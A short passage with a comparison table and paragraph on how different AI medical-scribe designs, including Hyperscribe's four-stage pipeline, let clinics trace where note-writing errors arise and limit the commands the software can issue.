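| Hyperscribe's four stages | Down to one of four stages, if the clinic keeps the logs | The software accepts only listed commands |
| One model from audio to commands | No stages to compare | The same limits can apply |
| Free text, transcript kept, separate checker | Speech recognition or note writing | The scribe can't draft orders |

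Hyperscribe's additional layers separate note-writing errors into errors in instruction detection, parameters and commands. This is most useful to a team that can change each stage separately. A hospital that buys a closed product and can only report faults to the vendor may benefit nearly as much from a transcript and a good checker.
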